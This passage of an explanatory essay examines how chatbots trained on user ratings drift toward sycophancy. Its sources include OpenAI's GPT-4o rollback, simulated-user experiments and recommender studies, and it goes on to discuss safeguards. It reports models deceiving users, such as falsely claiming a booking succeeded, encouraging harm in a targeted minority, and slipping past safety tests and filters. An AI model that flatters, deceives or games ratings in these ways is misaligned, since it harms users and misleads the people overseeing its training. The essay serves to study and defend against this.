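- The system can observe its reward from at least one situation that is known to be free of corruption.
- The system can observe its reward from more than 2q situations.

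The second condition works by majority vote. If at most one situation is corrupted, three observations are enough, because at least two of them will be correct.

When Maria rates a flattering conversation as it ends, she is judging the situation while still in it. A survey a week later, which the chatbot can't mention or influence, comes closer to meeting the first condition, and ratings from several people who read the conversation come closer to meeting the second.

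The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the judgement takes place, not on what is being judged. This assumption fits a faulty sensor better than flattery. If the chatbot has convinced Maria that the quarrel was entirely her colleague's fault, she may still believe it a week later. Three readers who all enjoy a confident tone could also make the same mistake, and a majority vote would then confirm it. Everitt and colleagues say that people's misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

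### Flattery learned from ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This kind of excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy.

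OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

Several small changes to training can together make the reward favor flattery over frank advice, even if no single change would. Suppose frank advice scores 0.3 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while flattery scores −0.5 and 0.8. If ratings have 60 percent of the weight, the combined reward is 0.42 for frank advice and 0.28 for flattery. Now suppose three changes to the training each raise the weight on ratings by 5 percentage points. Any one of them leaves frank advice ahead, but all three bring the weight to 75 percent, which gives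 flattery 0.475 and frank advice 0.45.

OpenAI mostly missed the problem in its checks before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial couldn't have revealed much, because OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of rating that had helped cause the problem.

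OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much training on ratings contributed to the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

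Experiments with simulated users isolate the effect of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

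Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error users couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users talked about wanting to take drugs, steal or become violent, and the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them the harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Average scores would hardly reveal this, because if each targeted user lost 3 points of wellbeing, the average over all users would fall by just 0.06.

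Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, and stopped the trained model from lying about bookings. But the trained model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided a bad rating, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

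Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change, even in the most harmful models. Reading a model's reasoning wouldn't have helped much either, because when the researchers had one model write down its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The results therefore show what a model learns if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings was unrealistic, because its users had good experiences after taking harmful advice. They also point to another study, in which models trained on feedback from real evaluators learned to mislead those evaluators about whether answers were correct.

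Real users do seem to reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. In a set of disputes where readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51 percent of the time.

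The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. Some got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others got one that didn't. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent higher on how right they had been, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that this group rated the quality of their chatbot's replies 9 percent higher. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

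A system trained on those quality ratings would move towards the sycophantic replies. This doesn't quite prove that the training would make people worse off, because the experiments measured intentions just after the conversation, not wellbeing, and some participants may have been right and had nothing to apologise for. But the ratings clearly reflect something besides the quality of the advice. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly reduced the effect.

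### Satisfaction surveys beside clicks

Social media companies have faced a similar choice of target for longer. Their recommender systems mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet. A platform can also ask users which posts they want to see, and include their predicted answers in the ranking:

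rank score = a × predicted engagement + b × predicted survey answer

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, tested how much the two signals differ. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

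Users wanted tweets like those in the engagement ranking only slightly more than recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's randomised experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Time spent would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether people wanted the political tweets they saw.

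Asking readers only how happy the tweets made them would also have been misleading, because the engagement ranking would have looked like an improvement. Its tweets made readers happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but also angrier (by 0.27), sadder and more anxious.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the resulting feed greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

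The results for this third feed are weaker evidence than the comparison of the first two. The researchers assembled it afterwards from about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, and nobody used it in daily life. A platform choosing from millions of posts might get a different result. To find out, it would have to randomly assign users to one ranking or the other for months and measure something besides their ratings and clicks.

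In newer studies, too, what people say they want differs from what they click on. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising order less than a random order did. Participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. Their feeds contained about as much news from the other political side as the engagement ranking did, unlike the feeds that Milli and colleagues built.

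How a platform asks people about their preferences also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that 48 percent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, while 29 percent preferred the baseline feed. When people set their preferences through a structured form instead, 33 percent preferred the resulting feed and 28 percent preferred the baseline, which was not a significant difference.

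Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so a ranking system has to predict most survey answers from the few it has. It then optimises the prediction, which may be least accurate for posts unlike any that users have rated. Combining survey answers with clicks makes exploitation harder, because a post has to do well on both. But it doesn't help with posts that people click on and approve of for bad reasons, such as lies that flatter their own side.

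### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

Several of these problems come from asking users for a score too soon. Anderson and colleagues propose that chatbot companies offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose the chatbot's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

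Companies would follow up with users days or weeks later to ask about things like regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. At first they would use the answers only to compare versions of the chatbot, not to train it. Studies could also use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale.

The proposal gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply each time, but over several weeks such replies may keep the user from facing the truth. Ratings of single replies would never show this effect.

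Follow-up answers are sparse. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations, 10 percent of users have switched on the new mode, and a fifth of those answer the follow-up. That leaves 2,000 scores. With a standard deviation of 2, they are just enough to detect a quarter-point difference between two versions of the chatbot, but far too few to compare thousands of different ways of replying. This is a good reason to use the scores for evaluation before using them for training.

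Even if follow-up scores were plentiful, they wouldn't show which part of a conversation affected the score, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a user receives 20 replies in a conversation and reports two weeks later that they regret a decision they discussed. Any of the replies could have contributed to that regret, or it could have had nothing to do with the conversation.

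Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get a more useful signal. The one that takes the least work is to rate single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would first have to show that these features predict good outcomes. The one that takes the most work is to collect outcomes for whole conversations and train the chatbot toward those that ended well.

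The third option is to train a model that predicts the outcome from an unfinished conversation, and to reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a follow-up score of 5.0 at the start, 5.3 after one reply and 5.1 after the next, and Maria then enters a 5.2. The rewards are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, which add to 0.2. The total is always the final score minus the first prediction, which no reply can change. The intermediate rewards therefore speed up learning without changing which conversation is best. This no longer holds if the company skips the follow-up and treats the last prediction as the outcome, because the chatbot can then gain by making the model predict too high a score.

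Critics might also call the plan paternalistic, since somebody has to decide what counts as long-term wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see its aims and can switch it off, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. This is a good answer for users who ask for a coach, but less convincing for those who most need frank advice, because people who enjoy flattery may never switch the mode on. In that case, the follow-ups will come from unusually receptive users and may overstate how well frankness works for everyone else.

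Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive by arguing that the alternative is to optimise engagement and retention, which also affects people's lives, but without anyone checking how. This argument supports measuring long-term outcomes but not yet training on them, because a delayed score can still be biased, as people's ratings of GPT-4o's personal advice apparently were.

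### Safeguards during training

A randomised control group that gets the old version or no advice removes the effects of seasons, news and problems that resolve themselves, but not reporting bias. In the quarrel example, flattery would still score 0.3 points higher than frank advice in a perfectly run trial.

The trial therefore needs an outcome that the company doesn't train on. For Maria's quarrel, it could be whether she and her colleague are speaking again after a month, or how well she has been sleeping. The company also has to keep this outcome out of later decisions. If it builds fifty versions and releases whichever does best on sleep, it is optimising sleep scores, and will favour any version that leads users to overstate how well they sleep. It could use one outcome to choose between versions and keep another for a final check.

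Independent annotators can judge replies without being the target of the flattery. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotators who will rate it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses as it can with users. The model can still learn what pleases annotators in general. Annotators also don't know how Maria's evening went, and they may miss subtle manipulation, as the filter did in the booking experiment. They are probably most useful for detecting problems visible in the conversation, such as false claims or unearned praise.

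A company can also limit how hard the system optimises, most simply by stopping training early or choosing from fewer drafts. In the rare-lies example, choosing from 100 drafts was better for users than choosing from 10,000. Everitt and colleagues analyse another limit, called quantilisation, in which the system picks at random from the options that score above a high threshold instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

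Suppose the app has 1,000 possible suggestions with rewards from 0 to 1, and one of them is corrupted, with a perfect observed reward and a true reward of 0. A system that always takes the highest observed reward could choose it every time. If q of the N options are corrupted, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), or about 0.97 here. Everitt and colleagues assume that good options are common enough for about 32 suggestions to pass this threshold. A random pick then has about a 3 percent chance of being the corrupted one, and the average true reward is at least

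(1 − √(q/N))² ≈ 0.94

The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common, falling to 0.47 when 100 of 1,000 suggestions are corrupted. Quantilisation therefore defends well against rare and extreme errors, like the persuasive lies, but does little about ordinary flattery, which a chatbot can add to almost any reply.

Finally, the company can watch for signs during training that the score is becoming a worse measure of wellbeing. The clearest sign is a score that keeps rising while the outcome left out of training stays flat or falls. Another is a growing gap between people's ratings at the end of a conversation and their ratings weeks later. The company should also look for gains that come from a small group of users and read a sample of their conversations, since the model in the experiment with simulated users harmed only 2 percent of those users. Unease among experienced testers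 is also a warning sign. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on such grounds even when its trials with users look good.

Small declines are hard to detect. If flattery lowers wellbeing by 0.2 points and wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 2, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline. A large chatbot company could recruit that many in a day. Maria's app has a few thousand users, who mostly ignore follow-up questions, so its engineers might never detect the decline. They would have to rely more on reading conversations and on limiting how far they optimise the score.
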